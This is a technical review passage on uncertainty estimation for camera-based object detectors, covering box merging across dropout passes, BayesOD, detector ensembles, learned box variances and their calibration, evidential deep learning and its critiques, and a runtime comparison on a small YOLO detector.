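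In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that these two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers want. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of the current model and the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and these need not be equal. They note that Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021) associate epistemic uncertainty with the model's internal state of information, while others measure it by density, variance or mutual information. De Jong and colleagues also cite Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) for the point that experts' definitions vary.

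Bickford Smith and colleagues would instead define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Its reducible part is the amount by which a stated plan for collecting data is expected to lower that loss. Under the earlier rule, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 9. If a box is real with probability 0.5, the operator's best action is to keep it, with an expected loss of 0.5. If the probability is 0.05, the best action is to drop it, with an expected loss of 0.45. The two boxes are almost equally uncertain for this decision, although their entropies are 1 bit and 0.29 bits.

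They accept that separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty is clearly useful for choosing new data. Mutual information can help with that choice even when it poorly predicts how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. Wizgall and colleagues defend the distinction more strongly, arguing that a user needs to know why a model is uncertain, and propose expected excess error as the standard for epistemic estimates. The disagreement is mainly about whether one pair of numbers can identify the causes of uncertainty, rather than whether those causes matter.

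### Acting on the wrong label

Fog creates uncertainty through both noise and ignorance, because it removes contrast and may be rare in the training data. More foggy images can help a detector recognize cars in fog, but they cannot restore an outline that the camera never recorded. A distant pedestrian who is ten pixels high in a wide-angle image may be ambiguous there but unmistakable in a telephoto or thermal image, so that uncertainty is irreducible only for the wide-angle camera.

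Learned variance is still useful in familiar conditions. Ries and colleagues cite earlier work in which it correlated with occlusion, distance and image quality, and argue that it indicates how difficult individual detections are, even for a well-trained model. But a high value does not necessarily mean that training data cannot help.

Suppose the errors in a box edge have a variance of 25 square pixels, and the detector attributes 20 to ignorance and 5 to noise. If doubling the training data halves the part due to ignorance, the engineer expects the variance to fall to 15. If the true split is the reverse, the variance falls only to 22.5, and the standard deviation drops from 5 pixels to 4.7. The project would then still need a better sensor to reduce the noise, after paying for a large labelling campaign.

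The opposite mistake, treating ignorance as noise, can leave a gap in the training data. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori note that systems that choose images to label should use epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty. If a detector's uncertainty about overturned lorries appears in its learned variance, such a system skips images of them. Adding a lidar may help measure the distance to an overturned lorry, but a lidar network that was never trained on one may also fail to recognise it.

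An engineer can test whether more data or a new sensor would help before paying for either. For data, the engineer can train the detector on half of the existing foggy images, then on all of them, and compare the errors on separate foggy images. If the errors barely change, more of the same data will probably help little. For a sensor, annotators can label the same objects with and without its images. A large rise in agreement when they have those images would suggest that the original camera was the limiting factor.

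## Controlled comparisons of sampling, merging and box uncertainty in camera detectors

Each dropout pass or ensemble member of a detector returns its own list of boxes. To measure how much these lists disagree, developers must first decide which boxes show the same object, and matching errors distort the uncertainty estimate. Several studies have measured the effects of this step and other choices by keeping the detector fixed and changing only how they sample detections, merge boxes or predict uncertainty.

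### Matching boxes across passes

Suppose two pedestrians stand side by side. Their boxes are 40 pixels wide and equally tall, with left edges at 100 and 110, so the IoU is 30/50 = 0.6. The detector returns these same two boxes in each of ten dropout passes. Grouping boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 puts all 20 in one group. Merging them gives a single pedestrian with a left edge at 105 and a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Because the passes agreed perfectly, this standard deviation comes entirely from the 10-pixel distance between the two left edges.

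Grouping by class as well as IoU does not help, because both boxes have the class "pedestrian". A rule that each pass may contribute only one box to a group would put these two people's boxes in separate groups. But this rule also fails if non-maximum suppression (NMS) has already deleted one of the two overlapping boxes in each pass, and not always the same person's box.

A stricter IoU limit separates the pedestrians but hides real uncertainty. At a limit of 0.95, two boxes of this width can differ by only about one pixel horizontally and still be grouped together. The boxes for an object with an uncertain position then split into several groups, each with a small spread.

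Developers must also decide how many passes have to agree. *LiDAR-MIMO* (2022), which merges the outputs of a lidar detector with several heads, keeps a group of boxes only if more than half of the heads contributed to it, and then averages its boxes. Under this rule, a pedestrian found in four of ten passes is dropped, even though disagreement matters most in such cases. The paper also cites work by Roza and colleagues, who found that different ways of merging boxes led to significantly different uncertainty estimates.

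Dadboud, Azad and colleagues (2024), in *DrIFT*, avoid matching detections across passes. On each pass, they assign each detection's score to every pixel in its box, then compute the spread and entropy at each pixel across passes. They report that this map captured domain shifts in drone detection better than NMS-based merging. But the map gives the uncertainty of a region, so a planner that needs a value for each pedestrian still has to separate overlapping boxes.

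### Dropout sampling with different groupings

Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) were the first to apply dropout sampling to object detection, in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*. They ran the SSD detector up to 42 times per image and grouped boxes using an IoU threshold of 0.95, because a threshold of 0.8 often merged different objects in cluttered scenes. In one example image, a single pass produced 9 boxes, while all 42 passes produced 393, which formed 29 groups.

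The dropout version of the SSD detector averaged the class scores in each group of detections and rejected groups with high entropy. The test set contained 30,000 rendered indoor images with 182 kinds of object, 100 of which were unknown to the detector. An ordinary SSD gave an unknown object a known label 18,331 times. With ten passes per image, the dropout version made 8,225 such errors at the same F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

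Rejecting high-entropy boxes from a single ordinary pass achieved more than half of that improvement without sampling, reducing the errors to 12,638 with a slightly higher F1 score. The evaluation also counted every correctly labelled group on a known object as a true positive, so several groups on one chair counted several times. This favours a method designed to leave several groups per object.

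In *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) used SSD with 20 dropout passes throughout and varied how they grouped the resulting detections. They trained on Pascal VOC and tested on VOC photographs, COCO photographs without any VOC classes, and underwater scenes.

Their main measure was the minimum uncertainty error. An evaluator rejects all detections above some uncertainty threshold, then averages the share of correct detections rejected and the share of incorrect ones kept. If the threshold rejects 10% of the correct detections and keeps 30% of the incorrect ones, the error is 20%. The minimum is the error at the best threshold, and a minimum of 50% means the uncertainty is no better than chance. The table gives this minimum in percent for different sources of incorrect detections.

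| Grouping | Errors on VOC images | Unknown objects, COCO | Unknown objects, underwater | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SSD) | 22.7 | 23.5 | 16.2 | 21.6 |
| IoU 0.95 | 22.2 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 18.6 |
| IoU 0.95, same class | 21.6 | 17.8 | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| IoU 0.9, same class, one box per pass | 20.7 | 20.2 | 10.3 | 18.2 |
| Hungarian method, same class | 20.1 | 21.1 | 10.8 | 18.3 |
| Density clustering of box corners | 21.3 | 22.7 | 12.7 | 19.8 |

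The Hungarian method assigns each pass's boxes to existing groups at the lowest total cost, with at most one box per group. It did best on familiar images, while the rule that uses only IoU and class did best on unknown objects. Miller and colleagues explain that the latter rule sometimes merges boxes from the same pass, which makes correct detections look uncertain but does no harm on images where every detection is wrong.

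The underwater images were also much easier than the COCO images for every method. A road detector is more likely to encounter unfamiliar objects in familiar streets, so the COCO result is more relevant. Some groupings outside the table gave a lower mAP than SSD without sampling.

### Merging before duplicate removal

*BayesOD* (Harakeh, Smart and Waslander, 2019) avoids having to match boxes between passes by combining the passes before duplicate removal. Its detector, RetinaNet, starts from the same fixed anchor boxes on every pass, so each anchor's output in one pass corresponds to its output in the others. As in an ensemble, the total variance of a coordinate is the variance of the predicted positions plus the average predicted variance.

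Suppose three passes place the left edge of a car at 100, 104 and 108 pixels, each with a predicted variance of 9. The mean is 104, and the squared deviations of 16, 0 and 16 average 10.7. Adding the mean predicted variance of 9 gives a total variance of about 19.7, or a standard deviation of 4.4 pixels. Three passes are too few for a stable estimate. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by two instead of three, the usual correction for small samples, would raise the total to 25.

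Like NMS, BayesOD then groups overlapping anchors, but it combines them instead of deleting all but one, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If a second anchor on the same car also has a variance of 19.7, the combined variance is 9.8. This is correct only if the anchors' errors are independent, but the anchors come from the same network and largely the same pixels. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the correct variance would be 17.7, so the method can make boxes look more certain than they are.

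Harakeh and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the minimum uncertainty error on COCO, calculated separately from box uncertainty and class uncertainty.

| Version | Box (%) | Class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full BayesOD | 30.2 | 24.1 |
| Standard NMS instead of combining anchors | 43.2 | 25.1 |
| Independent box coordinates | 30.7 | 25.3 |
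| Dropout spread only | 35.9 | 26.5 |
| Predicted variance only, one pass | 29.0 | 25.6 |

Combining anchors reduced the box error by 13 points, far more than any other part. Dropout slightly increased the box error and slightly reduced the class error. Combining anchors may help partly because the variance shrinks as more anchors agree, and real objects tend to have more anchors. That would help the variance separate real objects from false alarms, but it would not make the variance accurate in pixels, and this measure does not test pixel accuracy.

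The version with independent coordinates predicts a diagonal covariance matrix, with one variance per coordinate. The full matrix also includes the correlations between the coordinates' errors, but the gain from using it was only half a point. The correlations can matter more to a planner that needs an object's width. If the left and right edges each have a variance of 9 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the width has a variance of 3.6, but a diagonal matrix would give 18.

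### Combining different detectors

Different detectors in an ensemble may also produce scores that are not comparable. In *MOCAE*, Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues (2023) combined RS R-CNN, ATSS and PAA, three detectors with similar accuracy on COCO. When they pooled the boxes and applied NMS, RS R-CNN supplied 96.5% of the final detections. It had the highest scores but was not the most accurate of the three. NMS keeps the higher-scoring box when two overlap heavily, so a loose box scored 0.9 by one detector can remove a tight box scored 0.6 by another.

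The remedy was to fit a separate isotonic regression for each detector, on as few as 500 images, so that its scores matched IoU, and to leave the pooling step unchanged. The table compares the average precision of the best single detector with that of both kinds of combination. The LVIS figures are for object outlines instead of boxes, and the DOTA figures use a single IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Task | Best single detector | Combined, uncalibrated | Combined, calibrated |
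|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, the three detectors above | 43.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| COCO, three stronger detectors | 56.6 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| LVIS, over 1,000 classes | 25.4 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| DOTA, aerial images | 81.9 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

Combining uncalibrated detectors lowered accuracy on two of the four tasks. For the first three detectors, a better merging step raised the score of the calibrated combination to 45.5, compared with 44.5 to 45.0 for ensembles of five copies of one detector. Oksuz and colleagues attribute the lower scores of these ensembles to the copies making similar errors.

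All these tests used calibration images from the same source as the test images. If fog lowers one detector's scores more than another's, a correction fitted on clear days may no longer make their scores comparable. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) instead trains a gating network to set each detector's weight, so the result depends on whether the network correctly identifies the conditions.

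Removing duplicate boxes with non-maximum suppression (NMS) can also disturb the calibration of a single detector. *From Black-box to White-box* (2021) found that Faster R-CNN was fairly well calibrated on COCO before NMS and overconfident afterwards, while RetinaNet was underconfident before it. One likely reason for the overconfidence is that NMS keeps the highest of several noisy scores, which tends to be too high. Corrections fitted to the raw boxes also worked less well after NMS. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) therefore proposes replacing NMS with calibration that accounts for the overlap between boxes. With either method, developers should check calibration on the boxes that the planner receives.

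### Training a detector to predict its box error

*Gaussian YOLOv3* (Choi, Chun and colleagues, 2019) extends the YOLOv3 detector to predict a variance for each of its four box values, which adds only 0.04% to the computation. It scales the variances to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies the usual score by one minus their average. A box scored 0.8 therefore gets a final score of 0.72 if its average uncertainty is 0.1, but only 0.40 if it is 0.5.

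Compared with ordinary YOLOv3, mAP rose by 3.1 points on KITTI and 3.5 on BDD. False positives fell by about 41% on both datasets, and true positives rose by 7.3% on KITTI and 4.3% on BDD. The new training loss also changed the predicted boxes, so these results do not show how much the uncertainty contributed.

Higher accuracy requires only that worse boxes tend to get higher variances, even if boxes with a stated error of 4 pixels are typically off by some other amount. The Gaussian YOLO intervals that Timans and colleagues tested, for instance, fell far short of their target coverage.

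Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, tested how the training loss affects the variances that detectors predict for their boxes. They added a variance output to DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, and trained each on COCO with three losses: the negative log-likelihood (NLL); the energy score, which is based on distances between randomly sampled boxes and the true box; and direct moment matching, which pushes the predicted covariance towards the squared error. Each detector's boxes were about equally accurate under all three losses, so differences in the evaluation scores came mainly from the variances.

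They then measured the difference between the stated and observed coverage of the box intervals. Each table cell gives this calibration error on COCO, followed by the error on OpenImages, a set of photographs with the same classes from another source.

| Detector | NLL | Energy score | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.051, 0.033 | 0.007, 0.017 | 0.009, 0.017 |
| RetinaNet | 0.024, 0.018 | 0.006, 0.014 | 0.010, 0.019 |
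| Faster R-CNN | 0.005, 0.013 | 0.005, 0.012 | 0.011, 0.023 |

On COCO, training DETR with the energy score gave about one-seventh of the error that the NLL gave, but on OpenImages it gave only half. For Faster R-CNN, the two losses gave nearly equal errors on both datasets. Harakeh and Waslander attribute this difference between the detectors to their training boxes. DETR trains on many boxes that overlap poorly with their objects, while Faster R-CNN trains on few. The NLL penalizes a variance that is too small much more than one that is too large, so frequent large errors in training raise the predicted variances even for accurate boxes.

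This may also explain why the NLL versions of DETR and RetinaNet were better calibrated on OpenImages than on COCO. Their predicted variances were too large for the errors on COCO, so they would fit better on OpenImages if the errors there were larger. Such an improvement is accidental, and a larger shift could reverse it.

For DETR's badly placed boxes, those with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, the larger variances from the NLL described the errors slightly better than those from the energy score. Harakeh and Waslander still prefer the energy score because correct boxes outnumber badly placed ones by at least two to one. A safety engineer might give the badly placed boxes more weight.

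In DETR, predicted uncertainty fell steadily as boxes got more accurate. In RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, it peaked at an IoU of about 0.5 and was lower for worse boxes, so a very poor box could appear more certain than a mediocre one. These two detectors train their variances mostly on boxes with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9, so their variance estimates have little basis outside that range.

The researchers also tested COCO images with 18 kinds of artificial corruption, which made both class and box predictions worse. Among false positives, box uncertainty was lowest on the original COCO images, higher on the corrupted ones and highest on images with only unknown classes. This is encouraging, but learned variance does not rise under every shift, as Kendall and Gal found with their depth model. The result also describes groups of detections, so an individual false positive may still have low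 variance.

### Converting and correcting predicted variances

Many detectors do not predict a box's width in pixels. They predict the logarithm of its ratio to the width of the anchor, and a later step converts this back with an exponential. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, point out that the variance needs its own conversion. If the network predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the width for an anchor of width a has

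mean = a · exp(μ + σ²/2)

variance = a² · exp(2μ + σ²) · (exp(σ²) − 1)

With a = 50, μ = 0 and σ = 0.2, the mean width is 51 pixels and the variance is 106 square pixels, which is a standard deviation of 10.3 pixels. Some earlier detectors converted the variance with the formula intended for the mean, which gives 50 · exp(0.04) = 52 here. Sampling from the distribution also works but is either slow or imprecise. The exact conversion was up to five times faster and improved localisation by up to 1%.

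The mean grows with σ, so uncertain boxes become larger, by 13% at σ = 0.5. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues therefore include the same term in the training loss, so that the network learns to compensate for the enlargement.

One study found that the variances predicted by its EfficientDet detector were miscalibrated on KITTI and BDD100K, and compared two kinds of correction. Isotonic regression learns a curve from predicted uncertainty to observed error, with separate curves for each coordinate or class if there are enough data. Factor scaling multiplies every standard deviation by one number, so it needs less data but cannot correct one class without changing the others. The study also divided errors and uncertainties by object size, because a 5-pixel error is 2.5% of the width of a 200-pixel-wide car but 25% of the width of a 20-pixel-wide one. At best, calibration error fell by a factor of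 fifteen.

One of the correction options multiplies the standard deviations by the factor that brings them closest to the absolute errors, in the least-squares sense. For normally distributed errors, the average absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so this option would shrink perfectly calibrated standard deviations by about 20%. An interval of one standard deviation either side of the prediction would then cover 58% of the true values instead of 68%.

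Küppers distinguishes several definitions of calibrated box uncertainty, which can conflict. Suppose 90% of the errors in a box edge's position are 1 pixel and 10% are 10 pixels, and the detector cannot tell these cases apart. The mean squared error is 10.9, so a predicted standard deviation of 3.3 pixels gives the correct variance. But 90% of the errors fall within 3.3 pixels, while a normal distribution with that standard deviation implies 68%. Developers would correct this detector differently depending on whether they need accurate intervals or accurate variances.

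One of Küppers's corrections uses a Gaussian process, a flexible way to fit smooth functions, to learn a scaling factor that varies between predictions. The output remains a normal distribution, so a tracker can use it directly. A tracker typically combines the position it expects with the new detection, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. If the expected position has a variance of 10 and the detection has a predicted variance of 2.5, the detection gets 80% of the weight. If the detection's real variance is also 10, it should get 50%. Küppers found that calibrating the uncertainties significantly improved tracking.

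### Why the best method changes with the dataset

A controlled comparison can show what one change does to a particular detector on particular data. The effect of combining anchors in BayesOD is convincing because the detector and test images stayed the same and the difference was large. A half-point difference between single results, such as the one between full and diagonal covariance, could be due to chance in training.

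The ranking of methods depends partly on the mix of errors in the test set. In the grouping experiment by Miller and colleagues, the Hungarian method was 1.5 points better than the IoU-and-class rule on familiar images and 3.3 points worse on unknown COCO objects. If we take an average of the two results, weighted by their share of the errors, the Hungarian method is ahead until unknown objects cause about 31% of the errors. A shuttle on a fixed route and a taxi in a new city could therefore need different methods, even with the same detector.

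A shift can also change how methods rank by making errors larger, since methods that produce small variances do well when errors are small but may lose that advantage as errors grow. For RetinaNet, moment matching had less than half the calibration error of the NLL on COCO, but slightly more on OpenImages.

Different measures can rank detectors differently on the same images. Harakeh and colleagues applied their COCO-trained detectors to Pascal VOC and compared BayesOD with a version that predicts variances in a single pass and keeps NMS. The single-pass version had the better PDQ (14.2% compared with 13.2%), which rewards accurate box and class probabilities on matched objects. But its minimum uncertainty error for boxes was 49.5%, close to chance, while BayesOD's was 36.4%. A developer who needs accurate probabilities for matched objects might choose the single-pass version, but its box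 uncertainty would be almost useless for rejecting false alarms.

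## Single-pass methods and their cost on embedded hardware

Single-pass methods estimate uncertainty from one run of one network. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves about 33 ms to process each frame. If a detector needs 22 ms for one pass, ten dropout passes in sequence take 220 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres. Five separate networks run in sequence take 110 ms and need five times the memory for weights. Running the passes or networks in parallel would save time, but an embedded processor, the small low-power computer in a vehicle or roadside camera, may lack the capacity.

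### Repeating only part of the network

Developers can make sampling faster by repeating only the detection head, the last part of the network. If dropout acts only in the head, the backbone produces the same feature maps on every pass, so the program can compute them once and reuse them. If the backbone takes 20 of the 22 ms and the head takes the other 2, ten dropout passes through the head take 20 + 10 × 2 = 40 ms, including the backbone. Five separate heads on one backbone take 30 ms, which is within the limit.

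*Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection* (Hofstätter, 2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which a YOLOv5 detector took twice as long as it did with an ordinary pass, even with stored features. That may be acceptable for some uses. Hofstätter also describes a camera on a Vienna traffic light that warned drivers about pedestrians in their blind spot, with a time limit of about 100 ms.

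Sharing the backbone also limits how the samples can differ. If the backbone doesn't encode a dark figure against a dark wall, every head receives the same features without the figure, and all of them may fail to detect the person.

### Evidential classification

An evidential classifier outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of one set of probabilities. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a layer that outputs a non-negative number e_k, the "evidence", for each of K classes. Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters α_k of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. If S is the sum of the α_k, then

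probability of class k = α_k / S

belief in class k = e_k / S

uncertainty mass u = K / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty mass add up to 1. The table shows three possible outputs for the classes car, pedestrian and cyclist.

| Evidence | Class probabilities | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 2, 0 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 99, 99, 99 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 |

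A softmax would represent the last two outputs identically, as equal probabilities for the three classes. Zero evidence means that the network has no information about the object, whereas 99 units for each class indicate strong evidence that the classes are equally likely, as they might be for a blurred shape.

The main part of the training loss is

L = Σ_k [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)]

where p_k is the predicted probability and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the first object in the table is a car, the loss is 0.065 + 0.016 = 0.081. A further term penalises evidence for the wrong classes, with a weight that grows over the first ten rounds of training.

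Sensoy and colleagues tested the method by rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network confidently classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, applied the idea to continuous quantities, such as the position of a box edge. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over the unknown mean and variance of the quantity. From these it follows that

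prediction = γ

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

If γ = 412, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 32, the predicted edge is at 412 pixels, with an aleatoric variance of 16 square pixels and an epistemic variance of 4 square pixels. The parameter ν acts like a count of imaginary observations supporting the mean, so a higher ν gives a lower epistemic variance.

The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true value y plus a penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), that grows with both the prediction error and the amount of evidence. On nine small tabular datasets, the evidential network took 0.8 to 1.2 ms per prediction, compared with 2.9 to 3.8 ms for five dropout passes or five networks, even though these ran in parallel. It also had the best or tied for the best log-likelihood on all nine. These networks were far smaller than a detector, so the timings show only the relative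 speedup.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

A label gives an object's class but not how certain the network's prediction should be. In the car example, raising S from 20 to 200 without changing the class probabilities lowers the main loss from 0.081 to 0.067, whether the network has trained on ten similar images or ten thousand. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that, without a penalty on certainty, losses of this kind are lowest when the network outputs complete certainty, however few examples it has trained on.

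With a penalty, the learner's uncertainty depends on the penalty's weight, λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured this uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certain) to about 10 (complete ignorance). After ten tosses, it was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and almost 10 with λ = 10. After 100,000 tosses, it was still 1.6 with λ = 0.1 and 4.9 with λ = 10. A coin that landed heads 5% of the time gave nearly the same values.

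Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in those proofs, which had treated the entropy of a point distribution as zero instead of minus infinity. Their own derivation supports a similar conclusion. For a common family of evidential losses based on log loss, training pushes each α_k towards 1 + p_k/λ, where p_k is now the true class probability.

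Suppose the true probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the target parameters are 9, 2.5 and 1.5, which give an uncertainty mass of 0.23 and a probability of 0.69 for the first class. With λ = 0.01, the uncertainty mass is 0.03 and the probability is 0.79. The formula does not include the number of training images, so λ would still set the level of uncertainty even with unlimited data. A large λ also makes the class probabilities underconfident. The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues also has a fixed target, but there is no such simple formula for it.

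When Shen and colleagues trained on increasing amounts of real data, accuracy rose but the epistemic estimates stayed almost constant.

In regression, the likelihood depends on the four outputs only through γ, α and β(1 + ν)/(να), so different pairs of ν and β with the same value of the last term fit every observation equally well. All three rows below have α = 3 and a total variance of 20.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | 2ν + α |
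|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 3.5 |

These rows all fit the data equally well. The penalty is lowest for the last row whenever the prediction has any error, because 2ν + α is smallest there. An engineer who used the split to choose between a better sensor and more training images could reach opposite decisions from equally good fits. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and colleagues, 2022) also argues, from theory and experiments, that the method does not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

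*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compared evidential estimates with how much predictions varied among ordinary networks, each trained on one of 100 new training sets drawn from a known source. The evidential intervals differed substantially from this spread, especially on inputs outside the training range. For one type of loss without a penalty, repeated training on the same data also gave very different parameters. A penalty reduced this variation, but it did so by setting a total "budget" of uncertainty for the training data.

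*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) reports a separate training problem, in which the gradient shrinks to zero for examples in regions of high uncertainty and the network stops learning from them. An added loss term fixes this but does not supply the missing information about how certain the network should be.

### Ranking inputs and copying an ensemble

Evidential methods often detect unfamiliar inputs well despite these objections. Jürgens and colleagues point out that this task only requires unfamiliar inputs to get higher uncertainty values than familiar ones, so the values can be wrong. Shen and colleagues similarly interpret the methods as out-of-distribution detectors that learn a large total S for familiar inputs. In their tests on CIFAR-10, lowering λ consistently improved detection, although it also changed what the uncertainty estimates supposedly measured. A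 system that hands over control when u exceeds a threshold could use such a ranking if the developer tests the threshold in the relevant conditions.

The proposed fix uses several networks, but only during training. It trains them on different random subsets of the data, then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network needs only a single pass at inference, and its epistemic estimate falls as the training set grows. The method was among the best in tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it requires more computation during training. The evidential network also learns any mistake that all the original networks share.

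### Distance, density and feature collapse

Other single-pass methods, like the Mahalanobis distance, rely on distances between features. They fail if the network has discarded the differences that separate an unfamiliar object from the training data, a problem called feature collapse. Suppose a network has learned to separate cars from pedestrians only by whether an object is wider than it is tall. A litter bin may then have exactly the same features as a pedestrian in the training data, so its distance from that data is zero.

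The usual remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances between images. Many networks use residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights to limit how much g can stretch distances. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, the layer multiplies them by between 1 − c and 1 + c, so it cannot map two different inputs to the same output. But with c = 0.5, ten layers could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size or stretch it about 58 times. The distances are also measured between pixel values, and fog can change every pixel without changing which objects are present.

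Three well-known methods use features in this way:

- Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), by van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020), learns a central point for each class and scores an image by its distance d to each one, using exp(−d²/2σ²). The score is 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. An image far from every class therefore gets low scores for all of them, which a softmax cannot give. A penalty on the network's gradients discourages feature collapse.
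- The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), by Liu and colleagues (2020), replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training features. For a yes-or-no output, dividing the logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance, gives an approximate average probability. A logit of 3 gives a score of 0.95 with no variance but 0.79 with a variance of 10.
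- Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features after training. Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the ordinary softmax indicates aleatoric uncertainty. The density does not change the softmax score, so a planner that reads only the score gains nothing.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels et al., 2021) found that these methods scaled to realistic vision tasks and detected out-of-distribution data well, but were poorly calibrated under distribution shift. An increase in distance shows that an image is unusual, but how much precision drops depends on which features have changed.

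### Adding density to evidential networks

Recent fixes for evidential classifiers combine the two approaches. *GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) uses DAEDL, an earlier density-aware method by Yoon and Kim (2024), as its main baseline. DAEDL multiplies every logit by a factor that depends on feature density. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, a factor of 1 gives class probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, while a factor of 0.2 gives 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Using a factor of 0.2 is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 5 for that image alone. Mohammed and colleagues argue that DAEDL can rank images wrongly when a shift changes their features, because it estimates density separately from training the network.

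GEM-FI learns a measure of how well the training data support an image's features, and uses it to calculate a gate between 0 and 1 for each class. It multiplies the class probabilities by the gates and rescales them to sum to 1. It also combines several evidential heads on one backbone, with learned weights, so that the heads can make different predictions for ambiguous images without extra passes through the network.

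On CIFAR-10, GEM-FI reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for DAEDL, and roughly halved the Brier score, from 0.143 to 0.068. Its AUROC for recognising photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar was 0.951, compared with 0.893. Part of the gain may come from training GEM-FI on artificial unfamiliar examples, which the baselines did not have.

The gates do not guarantee lower confidence, because equal gates cancel out in the rescaling. For example, gates of 0.3 for all three classes leave probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 unchanged, while gates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 change them to 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. Mohammed and colleagues observed smaller gates on unfamiliar images, but they note that the network learned this behaviour and that the design does not enforce it. The loss still contains a weighted penalty towards the uniform Dirichlet, so the amount of evidence probably depends partly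 on that weight.

### A comparison on a small road detector

Hofstätter compared four ways to estimate class uncertainty with YOLO11n, a small detector for devices with limited computing power. The simplest takes one minus the highest class score. The others use three classification heads, 15 dropout passes through a single head, or an extra output that predicts evidence. Hofstätter retrained only the classification and evidence layers and kept the boxes from the original network. The samples therefore shared the same candidate boxes and did not need the matching step that Dadboud and colleagues list among the drawbacks of dropout.

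The table gives results for models trained on Cityscapes. Accuracy and AUROC are averaged over four datasets, which are two versions of Cityscapes with artificial fog and rain, BDD100K, and nuImages. AUROC here measures how well uncertainty separates correct detections from incorrect ones.

| Method | GPU, frames per second | CPU, ms per frame | mAP at IoU 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus top score | 715 | 48 | 0.278 | 0.901 |
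| Three heads | 518 | 62 | 0.264 | 0.827 |
| 15 dropout passes | 213 | 148 | 0.273 | 0.824 |
| Evidence output | 718 | 53 | 0.278 | 0.897 |

The simplest method separated correct from incorrect detections best and was also the fastest on the CPU. When trained on KITTI instead, it again had the highest AUROC (0.898), followed by the evidence output (0.891), dropout (0.800) and the three heads (0.794). None of the methods met a 33 ms limit on the CPU. The GPU was an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. The thesis reports no embedded-board tests or memory measurements.

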